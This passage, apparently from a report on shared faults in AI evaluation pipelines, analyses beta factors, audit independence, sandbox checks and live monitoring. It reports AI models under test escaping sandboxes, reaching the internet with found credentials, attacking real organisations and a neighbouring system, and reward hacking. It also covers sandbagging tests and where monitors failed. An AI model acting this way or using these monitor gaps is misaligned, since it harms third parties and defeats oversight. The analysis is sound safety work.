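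AI testers can send a transcript to a human reviewer when graders disagree about it. This works best with a few well-chosen graders. The nine in Kohli's study disagreed on 68% of the items, which would be far too many for people to check, and they agreed on the wrong verdict for another 29 items.

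## Calculating the effect of sharing on evaluation results

An analyst who knows which parts of an evaluation pipeline are shared, and roughly how likely each is to be faulty, can calculate how much sharing affects the results. The effect is different when one harness tests many models than when several tests evaluate one model. The probabilities in both examples below are made up because nobody has measured the real ones.

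### One harness for many models

Suppose ten models need testing, and any harness has a 2% chance of a fault that makes its results wrong. The testers can share one harness or write a separate one for each model.

| | One shared harness | Ten separate harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong results | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one wrong result | 2% | 18% |
| Chance of three or more | 2% | 0.09% |
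| Chance that all ten are wrong | 2% | Practically zero |

The expected number of affected models is the same because each model faces a 2% risk either way. With ten separate harnesses, the chance that all of them work is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one error. Sharing one harness reduces that chance to 2%, but an error then affects all ten models.

Whether sharing is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of errors. If each wrong result does the same harm, the two arrangements are equally good. If one dangerous model on the market is about as bad as ten, sharing is better, because it lowers the chance of at least one error. But the harm could grow faster than the number of errors, for instance because governments relax their rules when every leading model appears safe. If it grows with the square of the number, the expected harm is 2 with a shared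 harness (2% × 10²) and about 0.24 with separate ones. The shared harness would then be better only if it were less than an eighth as likely to be faulty as each separate one.

#### The case for sharing

Shared infrastructure might be much less likely to fail than each team's private tools, because ten teams that pool their budgets can afford more testing and maintenance than any of them could alone. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes the ad hoc scripts that researchers used before common harnesses existed as hard to reproduce and prone to errors. This is plausible, but the study covered only established harnesses, so it provides no error rate for private scripts to compare with theirs.

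More users can also find a fault sooner. Suppose each user has a 10% chance per month of noticing a given fault. A team with its own harness will take ten months on average to notice it. If ten teams share a harness, there is a 65% chance each month of at least one of them noticing it, and this takes about a month and a half on average. The expected exposure to wrong results is then 2 model-months with separate harnesses (0.2 faults × 10 months) and about 0.3 with a shared one (0.02 faults × 10 models × 1.5 months). By this measure, sharing is much better, even if the shared harness is no better written than the separate ones.

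#### The case against sharing

That calculation assumes that the ten teams look for faults independently. If they all run the same examples and trust the same documentation, they may all miss the same fault, and the extra users add little to the chance of finding it. A user may also assume that such a popular tool must be correct.

Wrong scores are easier to miss than crashes because they may look like the results of a slightly worse model. Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues that users had reported for 57 harnesses, of which 16,560 were about running evaluations. They used an AI model to classify these by cause, after checking it against human labels. About 8.3% came from code that ran but gave incorrect results, and the share was 25.9% among issues in the scoring stage. Both figures probably understate the problem, since users can't report errors they don't notice.

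Only five of the 57 harnesses can automatically warn of a drop in scores between runs, and only 13 calculate the uncertainty of a score. Large platforms averaged 29 reports of incorrect results each, compared with nine for small libraries that compute a single metric. The platforms may have more bugs because they contain more code, or they may just have more users to report them. Most of the harnesses test models on fixed questions and answers rather than as agents, so these figures may not apply to tests of dangerous abilities.

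The case for a common harness is good if its users check it and can correct old results when they find a fault, but much weaker if they only run it.

### Several tests of one model

Sharing is more clearly harmful when several tests are meant to back each other up. In the earlier fault-tree example, a developer, an outside firm and a government institute all test a model through the developer's endpoint, and the first two share a harness. The developer acts if any test finds the dangerous ability. Suppose the endpoint has a 1% chance of a fault, the shared harness has a 2% chance, and each test has a 5% chance of missing the ability for reasons specific to that test.

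The three minimal cut sets then have these probabilities:

- faulty endpoint: 0.01
- faulty harness and a miss by the institute's test: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001
- three separate misses: 0.05³ = 0.000125

Together they give a chance of about 1.1% that all three tests miss a dangerous model. The endpoint accounts for 90% of this.

Counting all causes, the developer's and the firm's tests each miss the ability 7.8% of the time, and the institute's test misses it 6.0% of the time. An analyst who ignored the sharing would multiply these rates and get a 0.04% chance that all three tests miss it, which is 30 times too low.

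The same calculation can compare possible improvements:

| Arrangement | Chance that all three tests miss |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.11% |
| Separate harnesses for the developer and the firm | 1.02% |
| A fourth test with its own harness but the same endpoint | 1.01%, for all four |
| Endpoint fault cut from 1% to 0.1% | 0.21% |
| Separate endpoint for the institute, also with a 1% chance of a fault | 0.19% |
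| Endpoint fault cut to 0.1%, and separate harnesses | 0.12% |

Adding another harness or another test barely helps while every test depends on the same endpoint. Giving the institute a second route to the model, even one no more reliable than the first, helps about as much as making the first route ten times more reliable. Separate harnesses become worthwhile only after the endpoint problem is fixed, when they cut the remaining risk by about 40%.

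The best improvement also depends on how the developer uses the results. If the developer acts only when at least two tests find the ability, the chance of missing a dangerous model rises to 3.7%. Separate harnesses reduce this to 2.1%, while the better endpoint reduces it only to 2.8%, because under this rule a harness fault alone is enough to make the developer miss a dangerous model.

These differences affect how much three passes should reassure anyone. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and the tests never raise false alarms. If the model passes all three tests, that chance falls to about 1 in 360. Someone who assumed the tests were independent would calculate 1 in 11,000.

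#### A similar calculation for AI agents

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta factor to three AI models that extracted hazard statements from a chemicals regulator's web pages. Software combined their answers by majority vote. The voting software is a shared part, like the endpoint, so the system fails at least as often as that software does.

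The three-model system's estimated failure rate was 3.6–6.2% of pages, compared with 0.05–3.6% for the best model alone and 8.2–12.6% for the middle one. If the voting software failed 5% of the time, the system's failure rate would rise to 8.3–10.8%, and it would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

Tunctürk and colleagues did not measure how much of the models' failure probability was shared, but tried every value from none to all of the best model's failures. The upper estimate changed by only about one percentage point because the best model hardly ever failed. Trying the full range is a sensible way to handle an unknown beta factor. However, the test covered only nine substances, each presented to each model ten times, so the real uncertainty is larger than the reported ranges.

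### A beta factor for AI auditors

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the beta factor to judge how independent an audit of an AI agent is. They ask whether an AI auditor will catch a fault that the audited agent has missed. The two may share parts of their substrate, the paper's term for model family, training data, tools, safeguards and host.

#### The common-shock model

In the paper's common-shock model, each shared component may cause both the agent and the auditor to miss a fault. Let *γ* be the probability that at least one shared component does so. If none does, each of them misses the fault independently with probability *q*. Then:

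P(one misses) = p = γ + (1 − γ)q

P(all of k reviewers miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The beta factor is γ/p, the share of a reviewer's misses that come from a shared cause. As with extra pumps, adding reviewers cannot bring the risk below γ. For example, if γ is 4.6% and one independent auditor and the agent would together miss 1% of faults, adding that auditor is better than adding any number of auditors with the shared weakness.

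#### Three grades and seven steps

The protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three properties:

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what auditor and agent share | Evidence: what protects the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model family, tools and host | Nothing; the agent gives its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or host, but not the model version | The agent cannot edit the logs, but its operator or provider can |
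| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud host | Digital signatures and an outside witness reveal later changes |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and separate access to the data | Secure hardware also guards against fabricated records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A government institute with strong legal powers and its own AI models could therefore still get only a 1 if it relied on logs that the developer could edit.

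To apply the protocol, an auditor first lists the agents, their tools and their access rights, then charts who pays, hosts and instructs each party. The auditor next lists the shared components, grades the records and tests the agent's behaviour on a different substrate. A named person, never an AI system, then gives the opinion, and the final report includes all three grades alongside it.

The auditor must also state what each important record covers, because an authentic record can be incomplete. When a verification company applied the protocol to its own records, it had to exclude 82 web addresses that its software might have read only in part. In 74 cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A digital signature would have protected such a record from tampering but would not have revealed that the rest of the page was missing.

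#### The 5.9% result

In the paper's worked example, a company's internal audit team audits an AI agent that checks invoices, using a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs. By the paper's calculation, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed in two classes: hidden instructions in a supplier's note and duplicate invoices with altered payment details. It finds none in the other two classes, altered logs and secret coordination between the agents, because those leave no evidence in logs that somebody can rewrite.

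The 5.9% is not a measured detection rate. It follows from three values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, or "declared":

- each agent misses 10% of faults;
- 90% of those misses come from causes the two agents share;
- the internal team reports 60% of the faults that its agent catches.

With these values, both agents miss 9.01% of all faults. The second agent therefore catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the second value from 80% to 95% and the third from 40% to 80%, this last figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The complete failure on the other two classes depends on a different assumption about which evidence an auditor needs.

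The calculation also leaves out faults that the human team would find by itself, so it doesn't estimate how well internal auditors work. It doesn't include the burden of false alarms either.

In the paper's results, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the audited agent finds 8.9% of faults in its worst class, while an internal team with a different substrate and better evidence finds 51.6%. Most of this difference comes from the paper's assumed beta factors, which are 0.90 for the shared substrate and 0.05 for the different one. It is plausible that the internal team would find more faults, but the sixfold difference should not be used to set an audit budget.

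### Where the 0.46 comes from

Only one of the paper's beta factors, 0.46 for auditors from different vendors, comes from measurements of AI models. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer it from Kohli's panel of nine AI graders, which was equivalent to about two independent graders. The formula for the effective number of graders then gives a correlation of about 0.44. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the common-shock model gives γ = 0.046, so β = 0.046/0.10 = 0.46.

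They compare this with the 0.005 to 0.05 expected under IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics. The gap is large, but both figures have problems.

#### Why 0.46 is an upper limit

The common-shock model assumes that a shared cause defeats every reviewer with certainty. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that the same correlation could arise because some faults are harder to spot than others, without any fault being impossible. Both explanations fit the results for one and two reviewers, but they differ for larger panels:

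| Number of reviewers | All miss, with a common shock | All miss, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If difficulty varies, the risk keeps falling as the panel grows, so γ could be zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and call 0.046 the largest value of γ consistent with the pairwise data. Under their assumptions, β is therefore at most 0.46.

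Kohli's results allow a more direct check. The nine graders were wrong on an average of 32% of the items, with a range of 28% to 36%, whereas Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed 10%. With the actual error rate and Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the common-shock model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on only 51. Causes that made all nine graders wrong can therefore account for at most about 16% of an average grader's errors, so β is at most about 0.16.

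This value is much lower than 0.46 but still three times the top of the IEC range, and it applies only to this panel and task. In Chen's study, by contrast, pairwise correlations understated how often all 67 models failed together.

#### Why the comparison with electronics is unfair

The IEC checklist covers random hardware faults, whereas AI graders make systematic mistakes. Reactor software is a closer comparison. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated beta factors for eight identical processors, arranged in four divisions of two, in a digital system that shuts down a reactor.

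| Failure affects | β for hardware | β for software |
|---|---|---|
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.43 |
| Both processors in one division | 0.12 | 0.57 |

For software, the two values add up to almost 1, so the processors have practically no independent software failures. By this standard, a β of 0.46 for graders from different vendors would mean that diversity removes about half the dependence.

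However, Bao and colleagues had no failure data for this software. They adapted a hardware checklist by giving more weight to diversity and human error, and widened its range so that β could come close to 1. The near-total dependence is therefore partly a result of how they built the checklist, although one would expect it from identical programs.

#### What different values would do to the example

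In the three-test example, a beta factor can allow for shared causes other than the endpoint and the harness, such as all three test authors misunderstanding the danger in the same way. The table applies it to each test's own 5% chance of a miss:

| β for unlisted causes | Chance that all three tests miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% |
| 0.16 | 1.9% |
| 0.46 | 3.3% |

The choice of β can triple the result. At β = 0.46, unlisted causes also become a bigger problem than the endpoint, so the analyst should look for them before paying for a better endpoint.

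### Do beta factors suit AI testing?

#### Faults in software are not random breakdowns

A working pump can break later, but a bug is in the harness from the moment somebody writes it. Saying that the harness has a 2% chance of being faulty may therefore seem meaningless, since it either has the bug or doesn't.

Engineers have two replies. The first is that a program's inputs vary even if its code does not. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* compares running a program to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an input, white if the program handles it correctly and black if it fails. The colours never change, but there is still a probability of drawing a black ball.

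This reasoning holds only if the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, the program starts from the same state each time, and somebody correctly recognises every failure. The chapter illustrates the last condition with a blind person who reports colours at random, so the reports give no information about the urn. A grader that marks every answer incorrect is equally uninformative.

When the conditions hold, testers need about 300 demands without a failure to be 95% confident that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. The improved endpoint in the example would therefore require thousands of verified connections under comparable conditions, far more than a tester could check by hand for each new model.

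The other reply is that the probability describes what people know. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study programs simple enough that they might never fail in a particular environment. Nobody can be certain of this, but people can assign it a probability and update it as they gather evidence. For example, if a harness has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a review that would expose half of all such faults finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%, even though the harness itself has not changed.

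This interpretation suits shared faults in AI testing better because it makes sense even for a single harness. Its weakness is that two careful people can start with different probabilities and may have too little evidence to reach agreement.

#### An alternative for simple checks

The same idea sometimes makes a beta factor unnecessary. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel that probably contains faults, backed up by a channel simple enough that it may be perfect. Both can fail together only if the simple channel is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so the chance that both fail on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

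An AI grader and a fixed rule that looks for connections to outside addresses could form such a pair. If the grader misses 10% of these connections, and there is a 5% chance that the rule has any fault, both miss at most 0.5% of them. The tester does not need to know how the errors of the grader and the rule are correlated. But the rule must cover every connection of this kind, and the result does not apply to other dangers.

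#### The tested model changes the exposure

A pump's failure rate might be fairly stable for years, but a harness fault can be harmless for one model and serious for the next. For example, a message limit can stop only the models that work for longest. A more capable model might also look for a weakness in its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach.

A beta factor measured on last year's models may therefore be wrong for this year's. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a particular pair in particular conditions, and suggests measuring it for each pair with planted faults. If a reviewer misses a model's own faults more often than independently planted ones, the reviewer's failures are correlated with the model's. The ratio of the two miss rates is 1 when the failures are independent. Measuring each pair takes more work than looking up a standard β, but the result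 applies to the systems in use.

#### There are no failure records

The nuclear estimates depend on decades of reports, and even those have become sparse. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, by Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, drew on recorded software failures in nuclear plants and other industries. AI testing has no comparable database of shared failures. The issues that Zhao and colleagues collected from harness users are a useful start, but they do not show how many tests ran without a problem or how many published results each bug affected. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a failure rate, let alone the share of failures with a common cause.

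#### What the numbers are good for

Rough probabilities can still show which improvement to make first, provided that reasonable changes to the inputs don't change the answer. In the three-test example, making the endpoint ten times more reliable helps more than separating the harnesses unless the chance of an endpoint fault is already below about 0.1%. An analyst who puts that chance anywhere from 0.3% to 5% can recommend with some confidence that the developer improve the endpoint first, as long as the developer acts on any single alarm and unlisted causes are not the main problem.

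An uncertain number sometimes has little effect on the result. In the reactor study by Bao and colleagues, more than 95% of the shutdown system's failure probability came from control rods jamming at the same time, so even a large error in the software's β would have changed the total very little.

The calculation can also help identify implausible claims. Claiming that three tests through one endpoint have only a 0.04% chance of all missing a dangerous model implies that the endpoint has at most a 0.04% chance of hiding the danger, and anyone who makes this claim should have to show evidence for that limit.

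But these numbers are too uncertain for a release decision that depends on the exact result. If a developer's limit is 2%, the example passes with a β of 0.16 and fails with a β of 0.46, and nobody has the data to choose between them. The developer should publish the range and the assumptions behind it, because reporting "1.1%" alone would suggest that somebody had measured it.

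## Catching a shared fault and correcting the results

Testers can defend against a shared fault without knowing exactly how likely it is, but they need to know which causes each of their measures addresses and which they have left uncovered. Nuclear engineers record this in a cause-defence matrix, a table that sets the possible causes of failure against a plant's defences. They developed it because earlier methods for analysing common-cause failures took little systematic account of a particular plant's defences.

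### A matrix for AI testing

A defence can act on the consequences of a fault as well as on its root cause and coupling factor. For the pumps with the wrong oil, an alarm that stops a pump before it seizes would limit the consequences.

The matrix below applies this to four faults in AI testing. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured how well these measures work.

| Measure | Acts on | Open network | Unsolvable task | Harness or grader bug | Wrong endpoint setting |
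|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every network path | Root cause | Strong | None | None | None |
| Run a reference solution | Root cause | None | Strong | Partial | None |
| Run a baseline model | Root cause | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Release new versions in stages | Coupling factor | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| State the scope as instructions | Consequences | Partial | Partial | None | None |
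| Monitor runs live | Consequences | Strong | Partial | None | None |

The columns show where a tester is exposed, and the last column is the weakest here. This is worrying because a single endpoint fault can defeat every test of a model. The matrix leaves out mistaken ideas about what the danger is. No check in the table would reveal those, so catching them requires task authors who think differently.

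### Checking the environment before a run

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Testers have to verify this before every evaluation.

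A sandbox can have more than one way out, so a quick check may not be enough. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. A test from the machine where the model started might have missed this route. It would be safer to try connecting from every machine in the exercise, with every credential the model could obtain there. The tester should also try one connection that is supposed to work, because a broken checking tool would otherwise make any sandbox look sealed.

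Even a thorough connection test would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, in which models exploited an unknown flaw in a sealed environment. Anthropic therefore wants testers to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends trying at length because a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. If a model finds a way out once in 1,000 attempts, 100 trial attempts have a 10% chance of revealing it, while an evaluation with 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of including an escape.

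Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for solutions outside the exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. But a task can become impossible during a run, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents when the target went offline or became unreachable. In long runs, the harness should repeat the check and end the run if the target is no longer available.

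#### Instructions instead of facts

Anthropic now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the statement becomes false, but the instruction still applies.

The effect of an instruction may fade as a run continues. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning would probably have given little protection.

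Instructions need to cover methods as well as targets. In AISI's July tests, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But OpenAI noted in its account of the incident that the prompt did not explain how agents could use the internet.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly and practising an emergency shutdown.

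### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check is a trial run whose correct result the tester knows beforehand. Different checks reveal different faults:

| Check | Expected result | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Passes | Unsolvable tasks, missing files, a grader that rejects correct answers | A grader that accepts wrong answers |
| Idle agent | Fails | A grader that accepts anything, a task that starts out solved | A grader that rejects everything |
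| Baseline model | Its usual score | Short limits, broken tools, many endpoint faults | Small faults, and faults that affect only newer models |

In a test of dangerous abilities, the reference solution is the most important check, because a broken test usually gives the reassuring result, "incorrect". Running the solution directly in the sandbox bypasses the harness, so it could miss misread commands or a message limit that is too low. It is better to have a script take the model's place and send the solution's commands through the harness.

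The idle agent protects against the opposite error, such as the one in τ-bench's airline tasks. In a test of harmful behaviour, the idle agent should pass and an agent known to misbehave should fail.

A baseline model goes through the whole pipeline, but its score varies by chance. Suppose it normally solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tester investigates whenever it solves 50 or fewer. This gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. A fault that lowers the score by 15 percentage points will trigger an investigation about 87% of the time, but one that lowers it by 5 points will trigger one only about 18% of the time. The tester can catch smaller faults by running more tasks. But if the fault was already there when somebody first measured the baseline, the score will look normal however many tasks the tester runs.

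The baseline can also miss a safeguard that the developer left on for the new model only. In its guide for outside testers, OpenAI asks them to report how many results refusals affected, which should help reveal such a safeguard.

Irregular usually ran a baseline model alongside the new one, but normal scores don't show that containment is working, because a model can get its usual score in an environment with an open connection. Containment needs a separate known-answer check. For example, a tester can run a harmless program inside the sandbox and have it try to contact an address the tester owns. The connection should fail and the monitor should raise an alarm. If the connection fails without an alarm, the monitor is faulty even though the sandbox is working.

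None of these checks will catch a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly, because the script, the idle agent and the baseline model will all behave as usual. OpenAI's guide describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but 52% of its responses showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, which makes the correct answers less reassuring.

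### Releasing new versions in stages

Testers can pin versions by specifying exactly which release of the harness, sandbox and grader a test uses, so that an update cannot change the test unnoticed. The log should record these versions so that people can later find every result that used a faulty one. When testers access a model through an endpoint, they depend on the developer to keep serving the same version.

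Pinning does not remove bugs from the pinned version, and testers eventually have to update. If they update every test on the same day, one new bug can affect all of them. They can weaken this coupling by releasing the new version in stages, much as a plant does by servicing its pumps a month apart:

1. Run the known-answer checks on the new version.
2. Run the old and new versions side by side with the same models and tasks, and change nothing else.
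3. Use the new version for a few tests that no release decision depends on.
4. Extend it to the remaining tests.

Suppose 50 tests use a harness, and users take three weeks to notice a bug in its new version. If the third step covers five tests and lasts a month, the testers have to rerun five tests instead of 50. If that step lasts only two weeks, the bug will reach the other 45 tests before anyone notices it.

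When the old and new versions give different results, somebody has to read the transcripts to find out which one is wrong. Side-by-side runs can also miss a bug that appears only in very long runs or only with future models. Staged release is the wrong policy for an urgent security fix. If a sandbox has a known escape route, leaving most tests on the old version for a month is more dangerous than accepting the small chance that the fix contains a bug.

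Organisations that share a framework such as Inspect could agree on which of them updates first. Anthropic's practices for partners do not include such an agreement. They mainly cover containment, so a tester could follow all of them and still publish wrong scores.

### Watching runs as they happen

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first search found attacks on real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, and a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of those six.

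Anthropic now uses a live monitor that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches the behaviour in the company's incidents, but this is a fairly easy test because staff built the monitor after studying those incidents.

Anthropic also tried out three monitors that it had developed for other purposes:

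| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers for released models, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's check on risky actions, share blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline transcript monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident, no share given |

The cyber classifiers also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, so their results are less impressive than they look. They would stop almost any hacking test, so testers can't use them for this purpose. The check in Claude Code blocked few of the research model's actions, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and the check had been told to allow such exercises. The offline monitor caught that incident only because the model had noticed the harm and described it.

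A monitor with a low percentage may still catch an incident, because one alarm is enough if it ends the run. Blocking individual actions is less effective than ending the run. When Claude Code's check blocked Mythos 5 in replays, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks the check would still have stopped the model in most cases.

Irregular intends to expand manual review but acknowledges that the logs are too large to check by hand alone. In a sealed sandbox, a monitor can flag every outside connection. When a test needs internet access, the monitor needs rules for what the model may do with it, which are much harder to specify.

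### How Anthropic searched its records

Once testers discover a shared fault, they have to find out what else it affected. Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first search, in July, to get results quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found the January incident in this set in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and logs from subordinate agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

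Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when the scan began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company needed the scan to find them. The known incidents therefore served as a test of whether the search could detect such incidents. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to detect than any that remain, since earlier searches had already found them.

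#### When the search shares the test's blind spot

The January incident was not among the original 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it. The search covered runs in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, but the incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments had it. The same mistaken belief can therefore spoil a test and cause the search to miss it.

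The larger scan reduced this risk by including transcripts that nobody had reason to suspect, but either stage could still miss an incident. The first stage could overlook a transcript with no visible network address, and no search of transcripts can find an event that the harness failed to record. In the second stage, Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models. It recognised the Mythos 5 incident, which the offline monitor had misjudged, but it might have misjudged a different one.

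Testers can make a search more independent by using records from another system. Billing records can show which runs took place, and the cloud host's network logs can show which of those runs connected to the outside. Testers can also plant a few artificial incidents to measure how many the search finds, and have another company's model review a sample. METR's request helped in a similar way, because Anthropic's staff had to find out what data they had in order to prepare it for somebody else.

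### Correcting and withdrawing results

After repairing the software, the tester also has to trace every result produced with the faulty part, much as a manufacturer traces a bad batch of brakes, because the repair does not correct results that people already rely on.

Suppose a tester finds a bug in three versions of a harness, and the harness has produced 60 published results. The logs show that 25 results came from other versions, so they can stand, and that 20 came from the faulty versions. The remaining 15 have no record of the version, so the tester has to treat them as suspect. With complete records, the tester would have had at most 35 results to correct, and probably fewer.

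The tester should start with results that cleared a model now in use, especially if the score was close to a danger threshold. There are several ways to deal with a suspect result:

- Rerun the test, if the model is still available.
- Keep the result with a correction, if the tester can show that the fault's greatest possible effect is small.
- Withdraw the result, if neither is possible.

Anyone who used the result in a decision also needs to know it was wrong. If a company released a model partly because of a false pass, correcting the published score does little good unless the company reconsiders the release or the model's safeguards.

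Evaluators have corrected results in different ways. Epoch AI gave the repaired FrontierMath a new version number. METR re-evaluated models on its new framework, and it lowered GPT-5.4's time horizon after finding reward hacking. OpenAI's guide recommends that evaluators who reject successes in this way report which ones they rejected, why, and how much the estimate depends on that judgement.

Conclusions may also need correcting. In September, Anthropic revised its July judgement that the incidents were mainly operational failures. The next day it corrected two details of the September report. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had broken into one neighbouring system, not several. The correction gives both the old and new versions, so readers can see what changed. However, the revised judgement appeared in a separate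 article, so someone who finds only the July report could miss it.

When containment fails, testers have to help the people affected as well as correct the record. This help may include revoking stolen credentials and removing malicious files. After its agents misused GitHub, UK AISI worked with the platform to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

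### Telling others who use the same tool

Irregular's customers learned about the problem much earlier than the public did. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told four developers in late July. The fourth, Google, was the last to disclose its incident, about seven weeks after Anthropic. The common-cause group was therefore larger than the first three disclosures suggested. Irregular had already told Google when it declined on 7 August to tell Martin whether other clients were affected.

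Private warnings are the most urgent because they let other users stop their tests. But they reach only users the supplier knows about and chooses to tell. Governments and companies that rely on the results need a public notice, even if it leaves out details that would help an attacker.

At least one scheme exists for sharing such information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a mechanism for its six members to exchange information about threats from advanced AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four developers in the Irregular case belong to it, but Irregular, AISI and Moonshot do not. A fault in a shared tool could easily affect organisations outside the group.

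*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends common security controls for outside testers and a system for reporting incidents. Irregular would like developers and testers to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence such as transcripts. Such an agreement would help because negotiating access during an incident takes time.

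Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that somebody has to compare the reports from different organisations, not just collect them. Analysts for the NRC's database search plant reports for related failures, because a plant that reports a broken valve may not know that another plant has had the same problem. Similarly, a developer may report a strange score without realising that the harness caused it. Comparing the reports is possible only if they include the names and versions of the shared parts.

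### What the testers and developers have promised

The four organisations below announced changes after the summer's incidents, but their commitments differ a great deal in detail.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default and checked before each evaluation | Review how it assesses requests for access | Allowed only with a specific justification | New setup protocols |
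| Task design | Confirm that tasks are solvable and state the scope | Agree on the scope with testers | Check that the intended route works | Agree on each setup with the customer and recheck it before each run |
| Monitoring | Live, with power to end a run | Set expectations for monitoring and for when to stop | Live, with power to flag or block actions | Better tools and more manual review |
| Progress | External cyber tests resumed under the new rules by 31 August | Review announced on 4 August | Main changes made by 1 October | Some safeguards added, white paper promised |

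Anthropic's commitments are the most specific, and the company says it also follows them internally. OpenAI mostly promised to decide on its rules and to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices.

AISI has reported the clearest progress. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it says it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, made the three main changes it had promised, and then resumed most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped, and AISI describes the work so far as only the first phase.

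Irregular's commitments are the hardest to check. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that an outside reader could not prove anything in Irregular's article false (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular's article gives no deadlines, names nobody responsible for the changes and sets no criteria for judging them. Woodward also pointed out that rechecking fictional company names before each run would help only if the real website appeared after Irregular had designed the test. That criticism is fair, but Irregular has also promised better control of internet access, which matters more.

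Irregular said in August that it would publish a white paper on safe cyber evaluations, including standards for internet access, but gave no date. It does not appear to have published the paper by early December. OpenAI had planned to take part, so a delay could also hold up agreement between companies.

#### Standards and the law

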